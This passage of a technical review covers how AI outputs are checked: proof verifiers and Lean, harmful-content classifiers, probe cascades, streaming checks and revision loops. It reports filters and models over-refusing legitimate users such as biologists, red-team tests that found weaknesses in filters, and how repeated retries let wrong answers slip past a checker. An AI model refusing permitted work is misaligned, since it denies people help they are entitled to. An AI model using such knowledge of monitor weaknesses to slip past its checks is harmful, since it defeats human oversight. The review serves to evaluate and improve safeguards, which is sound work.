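which is the reciprocal of the earlier formula for the accuracy of released answers. If 5% of solutions are valid, an expert using the Putnam100 rates would read about 13 solutions for each valid one after the vote and about seven after OSVerify.

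With newer models, OSVerify has found errors that other AI reviews missed. It found a genuine mistake in each of 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints, although their main conclusions still held after correction. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 55 years. Twelve rounds of review by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra found no error in an early draft, but OSVerify found one while running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an older generation of model than Astra. Liu helped develop OSVerify and co-wrote the proof. Successes like this also don't show how often OSVerify raises false alarms on real papers.

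### Writing out every step

A model can also check a proof by trying to fill in its details. Sun (2026) tests this method in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*. An agent divides the proof into steps and expands each one into a fuller derivation. The expansion must reach the same conclusion by the same route, so the agent can't replace a bad argument with a good one.

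For each step, the agent lists separately what comes from the proof, what comes from outside sources and what is trivial. An outside theorem needs a proof or a precise citation, and the agent must confirm that the theorem's conditions hold. Before marking a step as flawed, the agent must identify a specific error, such as a false statement, and recheck it. It accepts the proof only if it verifies every step, and rejects it if it confirms a flaw or makes no progress in five attempts in a row.

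Sun tested this on 11 valid and 10 flawed proofs from First Proof, a set of problems that mathematicians took from their own research. The figures are averages over three trials, and all four methods used GPT-5.4:

| Method | Valid proofs accepted, out of 11 | Flawed proofs caught, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One general check | 8.33 | 7.67 |
| Strict general check by a coding agent | 7.33 | 8 |
| Sentence-by-sentence check | 9 | 9 |
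| Expansion of every step | 8 | 10 |

Expanding every step caught all ten flawed proofs but rejected three valid ones, while the other methods rejected 2 to 3.67 valid ones. It was stricter than the general checks, with about as many false alarms, but it tied with the sentence-by-sentence check at 18 correct verdicts out of 21. The three false alarms involved conventions that the proofs left unstated. In one, the agent objected to dividing by numbers that could in principle be zero but that specialists take to be positive.

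The test is very small. Sun also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when told simply to find any flaws or significant gaps. He suspects that Gemini's training included published discussions of these proofs, which would make its result hard to interpret.

### A small trained specialist

A specialist model, such as a safety classifier, receives only the material for its task. Leni-Cell-S, for example, receives only the cell values and instructions it compares. Because a specialist learns from labeled examples, it can make the same errors as the people or models that labeled them, which may include the generator. It also can't reliably judge kinds of fault missing from those examples.

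Judging from Song's results, a small general model is not a good substitute. The lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash scored no higher than Claude did when Claude reviewed its own work in the same session.

Nie and colleagues trained OSVerify's validator to measure how much training helps, though the validator, gpt-oss-120b, is not a small model. Each training example was a proposed error labeled as serious or not. For faulty solutions, the untrained model supplied the labels after being given the correct solution, and an error was labeled serious only if the model judged it serious in at least three of five verdicts.

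With false alarms limited to 5%, training the validator raised the catch rate on Putnam100 from 70.4% to 89.6%. In the example above, the expert would then read about three solutions for each valid one instead of seven. The training data included competition problems similar to those in Putnam100, and the gain on research proofs was smaller, from 58.0% to 62.3%. On Hard2Verify, the catch rate fell slightly, from 84.7% to 83.2%. The untrained validator already confirmed almost every real error the proposer found there, and training the validator cannot help it catch errors the proposer misses.

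### A deterministic check

A deterministic check doesn't share the generator's training, so a mistake that looks plausible to a language model is no more likely to get past it than any other mistake. However, it covers only what someone has specified. If a model misreads a refund policy and also writes the test, its code can pass the test and still pay refunds on the wrong day. A program is also of little use for judging whether an apology sounds sincere.

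Mathematics has the strictest deterministic checks, and a recent release by OpenAI shows their value and limits. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model with results on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. According to Liu, OpenAI revised another 14 within days.

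Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. The three withdrawn manuscripts had none. A complete Lean proof would have exposed the sign error, because the faulty step would not have compiled. Checking proofs in Lean also helps with what the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck", since no mathematician can personally check every result.

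But a Lean file can be correct and prove something other than the manuscript's main result. Xena, quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), counts 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code and finds that in about 38 of them the code does not state the main theorem. Manuscript 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only one of the manuscript's corollaries. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main theorems, and a reader who assumed it did would be wrong about 13% of the time.

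Lean has also had a soundness bug, a fault that can let it accept a false proof. Xena therefore recommends testing AI-written Lean code before relying on it, and notes that nobody had yet done this systematically for the OpenAI manuscripts.

Even when the code states the main theorem, Lean can't check whether the formal version means the same as the English one. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean, warns that people still need to check that the two match. The exact comparison in *FrontierMath Erdős* is possible only because a trusted formal statement already exists for each problem.

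## Screening replies for harmful content

Systems that screen for harmful content rely mainly on trained classifiers and language models, because no program can verify that a reply is harmless the way Lean can verify a proof. These checkers can read the user's request, the model's reply, or both. The choice matters because a reply can be harmful even when the request is harmless, or safe even when the request is worrying.

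### Why the request and the reply can differ

Suppose someone asks a model to write a funny birthday message for a colleague. The request is harmless, but the model might write a joke that insults the colleague's religion. A check of only the request would miss the insult.

Suppose a parent asks how much of a painkiller is dangerous for a small child. A reply that gives the safe limit and a poison helpline number is safe and useful, even though someone planning harm could ask the same question.

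A refusal is safe, whatever the request was. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a small safety classifier with a rule that counts a reply as safe if the classifier detects a refusal. The rule can fail if a reply starts by refusing and then helps anyway. The published scores come from a different rule, which did better on average.

Some requests are hard for anyone to judge. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that harmful requests about hacking look very similar to common requests from people defending their own systems.

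### Four ways to arrange the check

| Arrangement | Main advantage | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Request only | It can stop a harmful request before the model writes anything | It can't see the reply, so it misses harmful replies to harmless requests and blocks safe replies to worrying ones |
| Reply only | It judges what the user will receive | It can't tell what an ambiguous reply refers to |
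| Request and reply together (an exchange classifier) | It can interpret the reply in context | It has more text to process, and the reply must exist first |
| A cheap screen that passes doubtful cases to a stronger checker (a cascade) | It costs much less than using the stronger checker on everything | The stronger checker never sees a harmful case that the cheap screen passes |

A cascade can use any of the other three arrangements at each stage.

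Screening only the reply can miss harm that depends on the question. For example, "Yes, you can safely double it" is harmless if the question was about the sugar in a recipe but dangerous if it was about the dose of a painkiller.

The best-documented comparison comes from Anthropic, whose Constitutional Classifiers are filters trained on artificial examples based on a written set of rules, or constitution. The rules here concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The earlier version used one classifier for requests and a smaller one that read replies without the requests. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier. It judges the request first and then, as the model writes the reply, judges the reply in the context of the request.

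The exchange classifier took about 50% more compute to run than the pair, mainly because a larger model now read the replies. Rereading the request adds little compute, since the software can reuse its stored work on the request.

To compare the two systems fairly, the researchers set both to refuse 0.1% of conversations in a public collection. On Anthropic's real traffic, the exchange classifier then refused 0.038% of queries and the older pair refused 0.073%. Testers trying to get harmful answers past the filters found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts against the exchange classifier and 13 in 695,000 attempts against the pair. The exchange classifier's lower rate suggests an improvement but could be due to chance.

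### How a cascade works

Google's cascade uses two thresholds. Let s be the cheap screen's score for a request, where a higher score means that harm is more likely, and let τ₁ and τ₂ be the lower and upper thresholds. Then

- if s ≤ τ₁, the system passes the request;
- if τ₁ < s < τ₂, the stronger checker decides;
- if s ≥ τ₂, the system flags the request.

In an invented example, 910 of 1,000 requests score below the lower threshold, ten score above the upper one and 80 fall between them. The stronger checker reads only those 80, so it can't catch a harmful request among the 910 or clear a harmless one among the ten. Moving the thresholds further apart would send it more cases, which would use more compute but leave fewer decisions to the first screen alone.

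The lightweight screen in Google's system is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations (the internal numbers it computes as it processes text). The model computes these anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Kramár and colleagues report that it uses less than a ten-thousandth of the computation needed to ask a language model.

The researchers tested probes on requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, and looked only for help with hacking. Their measure of error counted false alarms most heavily. A cascade in which the probe passed some requests to Flash for a stronger check made fewer errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. When the cascade passed about 8% of requests to Flash, its error rate was lower than that of either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide.

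Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short requests did badly on long ones, partly because averaging over a long text can hide a short harmful passage. One solution was to average over windows of ten tokens and use the highest average. Their work helped Google deploy probes in Gemini, but they studied only requests and left probes on replies for later research.

Anthropic's cascade reads both sides of the exchange and has only one threshold for its first stage. If the score is above it, the exchange goes to the second stage, so the first stage can raise many false alarms without refusing anyone. These are the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues compared:

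| System | Cost relative to the older pair | Traffic sent to the second stage | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair | 100% | | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | about 10% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | about 5.5% | 0.050% |

The two-stage cascade cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier. However, a more efficient second-stage classifier would have cut the cost by a factor of three without any cascade, so the cascade itself contributed less than a factor of two. Its first stage cost about a third as much per exchange as the second but read everything, so it accounted for

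(1/3) / (1/3 + 0.10) = 77%

of the total. Replacing that stage with a probe removed most of the remaining cost, and the final system was about 40 times cheaper than the exchange classifier.

For exchanges that reach the second stage, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Combining them works well because their scores are less correlated than those of two separate classifiers.

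The 0.05% refusal rate, or one query in 2,000, comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic in December 2025, when the system ran in the background without blocking anything. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with 0.38% for the version that Anthropic described in 2025. But in their own comparison, the older pair of classifiers refused only 0.073%, and two of the newer systems refused less than the final one. The final system's clear advantage over those two is that it needs less computation. Its rules cover only weapons, and a filter for more kinds of harm would probably refuse more.

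In OpenAI's 2025 cascade, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, a fast classifier first checked whether the content was about biology, and a second classifier that used more compute ran only if it was. Recognizing a topic is easier than recognizing harm, but this design sends every harmless biology question to the second classifier.

By July 2026, OpenAI had added more layers of screening. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), classifiers that read the activations of the two larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. Other software scans certain conversations and blocks unsafe outputs in real time.

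SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows why a check outside the model is useful. The biosecurity organization tested OpenAI's newest model with different safeguards switched on. With the separate biology classifiers off, an early version rarely refused the requests in one risky task, but every version with the full production safeguards refused them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version without this weakness. The safeguards outside the model had apparently been making up for a fault in its training.

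### Checking text while the user reads it

A system that streams its replies must either check unfinished text or make the user wait for the full reply. Suppose a model writes a 600-token reply at 100 tokens a second. If the system waits for the whole reply, the user sees nothing for six seconds, plus the time for the check. If it checks and releases 50 tokens at a time, the first words appear after about half a second. The fastest option is to show every word immediately and stop if the checker flags something, but by then the user may have read harmful text.

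The check itself can be quick. Figures in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) imply that a small safety model can give a verdict in about 40 milliseconds or less on a current Nvidia processor. Manohararajah and Thangarasa estimate that it would take a millisecond or less on a chip their company has designed but not yet built. Most of the delay therefore comes from waiting for enough text to judge.

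Unfinished text is harder to judge because the meaning of a passage can depend on what follows. A history lesson may quote a hateful slogan before explaining who used it and why. A checker that has received only the slogan may block a good answer. A model like GLiGuard, which processes the whole text at once, can use the explanation, but only after the reply is complete.

Unfinished text also complicates training. Suppose two replies start with the same harmless paragraph, and one of them then turns harmful. The training data label each reply as a whole, so ordinary training would teach the checker to give the shared paragraph a 50% chance of being harmful. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving most weight in training to the places where the probe is most confident of harm. If zₜ is the probe's score at token t, averaged over the latest 16 tokens, the weight of that token is

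wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

where the sum covers all the scored tokens in the exchange. A token with a score of −4 gets about 3,000 times less weight than one with a score of 4, so the probe can treat the opening paragraph as harmless with almost no penalty. Averaging over 16 tokens also keeps a single alarming word from triggering a flag.

Checking a reply repeatedly creates more chances for a false alarm. If each of the 12 checks on the 600-token reply above had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be about 1.2%. The real increase is smaller because consecutive checks read much of the same text. Still, one false alarm is enough to cut a reply off, so an operator should measure the false-alarm rate for whole replies rather than for single checks.

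In one test, Cunningham and colleagues counted a harmful reply as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point, even if the user could already have seen part of it. They acknowledge that the resulting catch rate may overstate the protection.

### Are replies easier to judge than requests?

One recent classifier judges replies better than requests, but most of its rivals do not. Replies might seem easier to judge because they contain the harmful material itself.

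Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, present a classifier from the AI company Reflection that scores requests and replies for 14 kinds of harm. They tested it on 3,195 requests and 4,338 replies, all in English, and set each model's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of the safe items. These are the catch rates, with the reasoning models at their highest effort settings:

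| Model | Harmful requests caught | Harmful replies caught |
|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 78.6% | 93.2% |
| Shieldstral-1.0-3B | 40.4% | 65.7% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (average of two modes) | 45.2% | 65.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.2% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 66.1% | 39.5% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 66.1% | 35.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | 62.3% | 31.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 46.6% | 31.0% |

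Five of the seven rivals caught a larger share of the harmful requests than of the harmful replies, partly because of the 5% limit on false flags. Those five are reasoning models, whose scores tend to be close to 0 or 1. At their normal settings they flagged 9% to 13% of safe replies, and the much stricter threshold needed to get below 5% also removed many correct flags. With a 10% limit, GLM-5.3-Flash caught a larger share of the replies than of the requests, but the other four still didn't.

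The requests and replies were also different items, and their labels came from different sources. The requests came in prepared groups, from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, while the replies were labelled by a vote of three language models. The 15-point gap for Iris Content Guard may therefore be due as much to the test items as to a general difference between requests and replies. Every reply came with its request, so the 93.2% doesn't measure performance on replies alone.

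Reflection built both the classifier and the test, and the classifier had learned Reflection's policy in training. On public tests, after the researchers removed items whose labels conflicted with that policy, the best large reasoning models did slightly better than the classifier but used much more computing power.

Reflection designed Iris Content Guard for staff who review stored conversations. A false-alarm rate of 5% would be far too high for blocking live replies. OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would break its harassment policy. If harmful replies were that rare, a checker with the rates above would catch eight harmful replies in every 100,000 and wrongly flag about 5,000 harmless ones. The false-alarm rate would probably be lower on ordinary traffic, because Reflection's test deliberately includes borderline cases. Ovalle and colleagues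 recommend that each team choose its own thresholds using a labeled sample of its conversations.

### Refusing legitimate users

The main objection to these filters is that they refuse people with good reasons for asking, and may refuse some groups more often than others. There is strong evidence that they refuse people with good reasons. Even when the average rate of these refusals is low, the rate can be high among people who work on sensitive subjects, such as biologists.

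SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks how models from ten developers respond to 542 biology prompts written by specialists. The prompts cover three levels of risk: topics that SecureBio thinks developers should restrict, topics for verified researchers, and biology that should be open to everyone. In early November 2026, the share of benign prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%.

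Some of those prompts are deliberately close to the boundary, and the score doesn't separate refusals by the model from refusals by a filter, so it can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 0.05% on all traffic. But a biologist could reasonably find the score more relevant than the 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues also found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

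The safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful hacking activity as those on earlier models, but OpenAI warns that they can also hinder harmless users.

There is less evidence about bias. One source of bias is the policy, since people disagree about what counts as harmful. Ovalle and colleagues had two language models compare ten public tests with Reflection's policy, and both models rejected the original label for about 16% of items. Most of those items were originally labeled harmful, so whether a user gets an answer could depend on which policy is used.

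Language is another likely source of bias. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) report in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* that safety tests in languages other than English are scarce, and that the communities most affected by AI's harms have too little say in how developers define and prevent them. A classifier can also learn its labelers' misunderstandings of a dialect or a community's slang. But Anthropic's overall refusal rate and Reflection's English-only test don't compare groups of users, so they can't show whether such a bias exists. An operator would need to measure false alarms separately for each language and group.

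One way to address the objection is to judge the answer along with the request, which would let the parent asking about painkillers get a safe answer. Another is to offer an alternative to a flat refusal. OpenAI lets users of ChatGPT and its coding agent retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model, and it reserves the most sensitive abilities for people it has approved. The approval system helps established professionals most, since a student or an independent researcher may find it harder to get approved.

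A model can refuse fewer harmless requests without answering more harmful ones. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and refused fewer harmless ones. OpenAI ran these tests without its production filters, so the improvement was in the model itself.

Finally, an operator can set a different threshold for each kind of harm. Iris Content Guard gives 14 separate scores, so a company could block a reply about weapons at a fairly low score and one about insults only at a high score. In Reflection's test, a single threshold for all harms caught 88% of harmful requests related to grooming and coercive control but only 61% of those about chemical weapons.

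## Sending a failed answer back for revision

When a system flags an answer, it can send the answer back to the model with a list of faults and check the new version instead of refusing the user. Revision can fix answers that a single check would only block, but each recheck is another chance for a wrong answer to pass.

### The loop step by step

1. Check: the checker compares the current answer with the request and with any other standard, such as the shop's refund policy.
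2. Accept: if the answer passes, the system releases it.
3. Stop: if the answer fails and the system has already made the largest permitted number of revisions (the retry cap), it refuses, withholds the answer or calls a person.
4. Report: otherwise, the checker lists the faults and where each one is.
5. Revise: the model writes a new version, and the loop returns to step 1.

A system that limits the number of revisions has to check the last one before stopping, or that revision will be wasted. *VeriMath* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes mathematics exam questions and repairs each one at most three times. The published algorithm ends immediately after the third repair, so it could never accept a question that needed all three. In the paper's worked example, however, the system rechecks such a question and accepts it, so the software evidently differs from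 the published algorithm.

The report in step 4 should identify the specific error, such as "The reply says ten days but the policy says ten working days," so the model can correct it. If the report says only "The reply is wrong," the model must reconsider with almost no new information, which often makes answers worse.

### An Olympiad pipeline

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a competition in which school students attempt six problems, each requiring a complete proof. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) built a loop for these problems in which one model does every job, with different instructions for each.

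The model first writes a solution and then gets a second turn to improve it. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 tokens of reasoning per request and almost always ran out on the first turn, so the second turn let it continue.

The model then acts as a verifier, checking the solution step by step and writing a bug report without fixing anything. The report separates critical errors, such as a false calculation, from justification gaps, where the conclusion may be right but the argument is incomplete. After a critical error, the verifier skips the steps that depend on it and checks the rest. After a gap, it assumes the step's conclusion is true and continues. One report can therefore cover problems throughout the proof, which reduces the number of revision rounds.

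An optional review deletes false alarms from the report before the model corrects the solution. If the model still disagrees with an item, its instructions encourage it to clarify the passage, as an author might after a referee misreads a paper. This is a sensible way to handle a false alarm because the model can keep a sound argument and change only the explanation.

The verifier then checks the new version. Huang and Yang accept a solution only if it passes five times, and give up on one that keeps showing critical errors or major gaps.

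The pipeline solved five of the six problems from 2025 with each of three models. For comparison, Huang and Yang cite tests by MathArena, a group that evaluates models on mathematics competitions. In those tests, each model wrote 32 solutions to each problem and chose the best for human grading. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%.

The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of the loop. Huang and Yang ran the whole pipeline "some number of times" to get a correct solution, so it may have used far more computation than the 32 attempts. Their main evidence that the solutions are right is the published proofs.

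Outside tests of the pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Pro gave very different results. On a 2025 competition for university students, MathArena found that it raised the score from 57.7% to 94.5%. The gains were much smaller when Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, had experts grade proofs of 60 Olympiad-style problems:

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | With the pipeline |
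|---|---|---|
| 30 basic problems | 55.2% | 69.5% |
| 30 advanced problems | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| The 18 advanced problems that were newly written | 15.9% | 17.5% |

The loop made almost no difference on the new problems. A likely reason is that a bug report can help a model repair a nearly correct proof but can't supply a missing idea.

### Loops on research problems

According to *Turing Agent* (2026), mathematical agents are increasingly designed to write, criticize and revise proofs repeatedly. Liu compares one such agent, Rethlas, to a mathematician working with a referee.

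Aletheia, the Google DeepMind agent that attempted the 700 Erdős problems, has a Generator, a Verifier and a Reviser. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes these parts. In Google DeepMind's (2026) diagram, a correct solution goes straight to the output, and one that needs minor fixes goes to the Reviser. The loop runs until the Verifier approves a solution or the agent reaches a limit on attempts.

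Aletheia often returns no answer, which saves mathematicians from reading bad proofs. On a set of PhD-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60% of the questions and got more than 82% of those right. On the Erdős problems, its Verifier approved 212 solutions, but 137 of the 200 that mathematicians could grade were fundamentally flawed.

Aletheia did better on First Proof, whose problems come from mathematicians' own research. Feng and colleagues ran it twice on ten problems, using a different version of Gemini each time. Each run returned six solutions, and by majority expert opinion four were right in one run and five in the other. Newer models may explain part of the improvement. Also, nearly all the Erdős problems Aletheia tried were listed on the website as unsolved, so the Verifier probably had many more wrong proofs to reject.

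*QED*, the proof-writing system that compares problem statements word by word, has a separate verifier that receives only the problem and the finished proof. Its developers had found that models gave up on plans too easily. A model that met a difficult step would switch to another strategy, meet another difficult step and switch again. For hard problems, QED therefore has an agent that diagnoses each failure and chooses one of three responses:

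| Diagnosis | Response | Example limit |
|---|---|---|
| The plan is sound but the proof has errors | Rewrite the proof under the same plan | 3 proofs per version of a plan |
| The plan has gaps | Revise the plan, then write a new proof | 2 revisions per plan |
| The whole approach is flawed | Make a new plan from scratch | 3 plans |

These limits allow at most 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 proofs. The successful runs usually needed far fewer, between one and six.

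QED solved five of 18 research projects that experts had proposed. With GPT-5.5 as the model, its verifier examined 214 candidate proofs across all 18 projects and accepted 17. Experts confirmed all 17, so the observed catch rate for faulty proofs was 100%. With only 17 accepted proofs, however, the 95% confidence interval for the share of accepted proofs that are wrong extends to about 20%. The paper doesn't report how many of the 197 rejected proofs were sound, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

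The developers also ran GPT-5.5 Pro without the loop five times on each of two of the solved problems, and none of the ten attempts was complete. QED's simpler loop, which has no separate planning, also failed on both. This suggests the planning was important, but the developers chose these two problems because the full system had solved them, so the comparison favors that system.

### How retrying lets wrong answers through

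Suppose a request is beyond the model's ability, so every attempt is wrong, and the checker misses 20% of wrong answers. With one attempt, the chance of releasing a wrong answer is 20%. With k attempts and independent misses, it is

1 − (1 − 0.2)^k

which is 36% for two attempts, 49% for three and 67% for five. Out of 100 such requests, one attempt would release 20 wrong answers and stop 80. Five attempts would release 67 and stop only 33. The checker is no worse than before, but the system keeps asking it until it makes a mistake.

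This is consistent with the earlier result that discarding flagged answers and trying again can raise accuracy, because that result assumes new attempts are as good on average as the first ones. In practice, easy requests pass early, so later attempts are mostly for requests the model handles badly.

One defence is to require several passes. If the misses are independent, a wrong answer passes n checks with probability 0.2^n. The cost is that a sound answer also has to pass every time. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the checker rejects it at least once with probability 1 − 0.9^n. For a single answer, that gives:

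| Passes required | Wrong answers released if misses are independent | Wrong answers released if all misses share a cause | Sound answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 20% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 20% | 41% |

The last column assumes independent false alarms. If they share a cause too, the figure stays at 10%.

Real checkers fall between the two extremes. Suppose that of every 100 wrong answers, a checker can never recognize 15, perhaps because it misreads the refund policy, and randomly misses one in 17 of the other 85, which is 5 more. A single check then misses 20. With five checks, the checker catches nearly all of the 85 but still releases the 15.

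Huang and Yang write that if their verifier misses a critical error, running it a few more times would very likely catch it. This is true only if the misses are random, and they did not measure how often the verifier catches errors. The same model wrote and checked the proofs, so it seems likely to repeat some of its errors when checking.

When the checker's mistakes share a cause, each retry adds less risk of approving a wrong answer than the formula predicts. A checker that misreads the policy the same way every time will approve a given kind of wrong answer on the first attempt or never. The 67% is therefore close to a worst case for a checker that misses 20% of wrong answers.

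### A counter that resets

Nguyen and colleagues' VeriMath accepts an exam question only after it passes three checks in a row. If the question fails a check, it is repaired and the count has to restart from zero, because any earlier passes were for the unrepaired version.

With three repairs, a question can have up to four versions. At the rates above, and if errors are independent, a sound question that the repairs don't damage would be accepted about 99.5% of the time, because it is rejected only if all four versions raise false alarms. A question that stayed wrong through all four versions would be accepted about 3% of the time. In theory, this is much better than five passes without repairs.

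Nguyen and colleagues tested VeriMath on 50 requests for questions from Vietnam's final-year school curriculum, using two small open models. The system accepted 47 questions (94%) with each model, but teachers who didn't know which model had written a question judged only about 56% of those they reviewed ready to use.

The teachers rated about 94% to 96% of the questions correct, so mathematical errors were not the main reason questions failed. A question also needed at least four out of five for clarity and for matching the requested difficulty. The same model wrote and checked each question, and it seems to have been a poor judge of what a teacher would find clear, which more passes wouldn't have fixed.

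### When the feedback is perfect

A loop can also fail because the model doesn't act on a correct report. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, isolated this problem by using deterministic checks that reported every remaining fault after each revision. They gave 19 models 480 tasks of each of three kinds:

- Exact length: write a set number of words and keep certain words or phrases. The report gives the current count, the target and the number of words to add or delete, along with any missing phrases.
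- Lexical: use certain words, sometimes in set positions or at the ends of sentences.
- Compositional: write a set number of sentences while avoiding forbidden words or keeping each sentence within a length limit.

Each model wrote its own draft and could revise it up to eight times. It succeeded if any version met all the requirements at once. These are the success rates for some of the models and the average for all 19:

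| Model | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 43.0% | 65.4% | 98.5% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% | 17.4% |
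| All 19 models | 42.2% | 47.3% | 77.1% | 55.5% |

The best models almost always succeed at these tasks, so the problem mainly affects smaller and older models, which operators may still choose because they are cheap. But size predicts performance poorly, as Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, beat several much larger ones.

The number of useful revision rounds depended on the task. Several models kept improving until the last revisions on exact-length tasks, but most of the gains on the other two kinds of task came early.

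Models differ in how well they revise even when they start from the same drafts. Jiang and colleagues had pairs of models each revise the same drafts on 240 exact-length tasks. When both models started from GLM-4 9B's drafts, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 85.4% of the time and GLM-4 succeeded 8.3% of the time. Llama led by at least 42 percentage points in all six such comparisons.

The researchers also measured how closely a revision follows an instruction to add or cut an exact number of words. A draft of W words with a target of N has an error of d = W − N. A revision that changes the count by a leaves an error of d + a, so a perfect revision has a = −d. For Qwen3 30B-A3B, the median change was zero for every request tested between cutting 10 words and adding 20. Qwen3 32B could cut too many words when asked to shorten a text and add too few when asked to lengthen it. These patterns were consistent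 on new texts.

### Going around in circles

In the same study, the model returned a version identical to an earlier one in 84.8% of failed runs on exact-length tasks, 78.7% on lexical tasks and 90.2% on compositional tasks. About half to 70% of failed runs, depending on the task, ended with three identical versions in a row.

Repetition also predicted later failure, though this doesn't show that it caused the failure. On exact-length tasks still unsolved after four revisions, models that had repeated themselves more were much less likely to succeed in the remaining four, even after Jiang and colleagues adjusted for how far the text was from its target.

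To test whether the old conversation keeps a model repeating itself, the researchers waited until a model repeated itself, then deleted the earlier drafts and feedback, leaving only the task, the current draft and the latest report. On exact-length tasks, this raised the chance of the model writing something new on its next turn by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 for GLM-4 9B. But the final success rate rose by only 11 points for Llama, to 21.7%, and 5 points for GLM, to 8.3%. With other models and tasks, deleting the history sometimes made repetition worse.

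A fresh start is worth trying but won't always work. A simpler precaution is to compare each new version with all the earlier ones and, if it matches one, stop the loop or switch to another model. This matters more when the checker is a language model, because it may approve an answer on the fifth reading after rejecting it on the first four.

### Editing the fault in place

Sending feedback as a new message leaves the faulty answer in the conversation and usually makes the model write the whole answer again. *In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways this can go wrong: the model makes a correct part wrong, ignores the feedback, or makes the correction and then reasons wrongly from it.

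Their alternative is to edit the faulty passage in the earlier answer, delete whatever depended on it and have the model continue from there. In the shop's email, software would change "ten days" to "ten working days", delete the later sentence that gives the expected date, and let the model write the rest again. The greeting and the apology would stay unchanged.

Choi and colleagues compared this with ordinary feedback, and with a version that made the same edit but sent the edited answer back as a new message after the full conversation. These are the shares of questions that two small models had answered correctly by the ninth round:

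| Model and test | First answer | Ordinary feedback | Edited answer as a new message | Edited in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, hard science questions | 10.3% | 46.0% | 61.1% | 69.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B, hard science questions | 5.6% | 27.0% | 51.6% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, competition mathematics | 55.0% | 86.2% | 85.8% | 92.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B, competition mathematics | 49.2% | 82.8% | 84.6% | 87.6% |

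On the science questions, most of the gain came from making the edit. On mathematics, the edit alone made little difference, and continuing from a clean text helped more.

The conditions were favorable because GPT-5-mini, a stronger model, was given the correct answer when it wrote the feedback, and it also made the edits. A real checker seldom knows the answer. In-place editing also did better when the feedback covered only what was wrong and not how to fix it, so its advantage doesn't depend entirely on receiving the correction. The study didn't test whether this advantage holds for the strongest current models, which already follow exact feedback well.

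The method suits faults in a specific part of an answer. It is less useful when the answer is too long or leaves out a required section. It also depends on deleting everything that relied on the error. If the shop's software failed to delete the expected date, the email would contradict itself.

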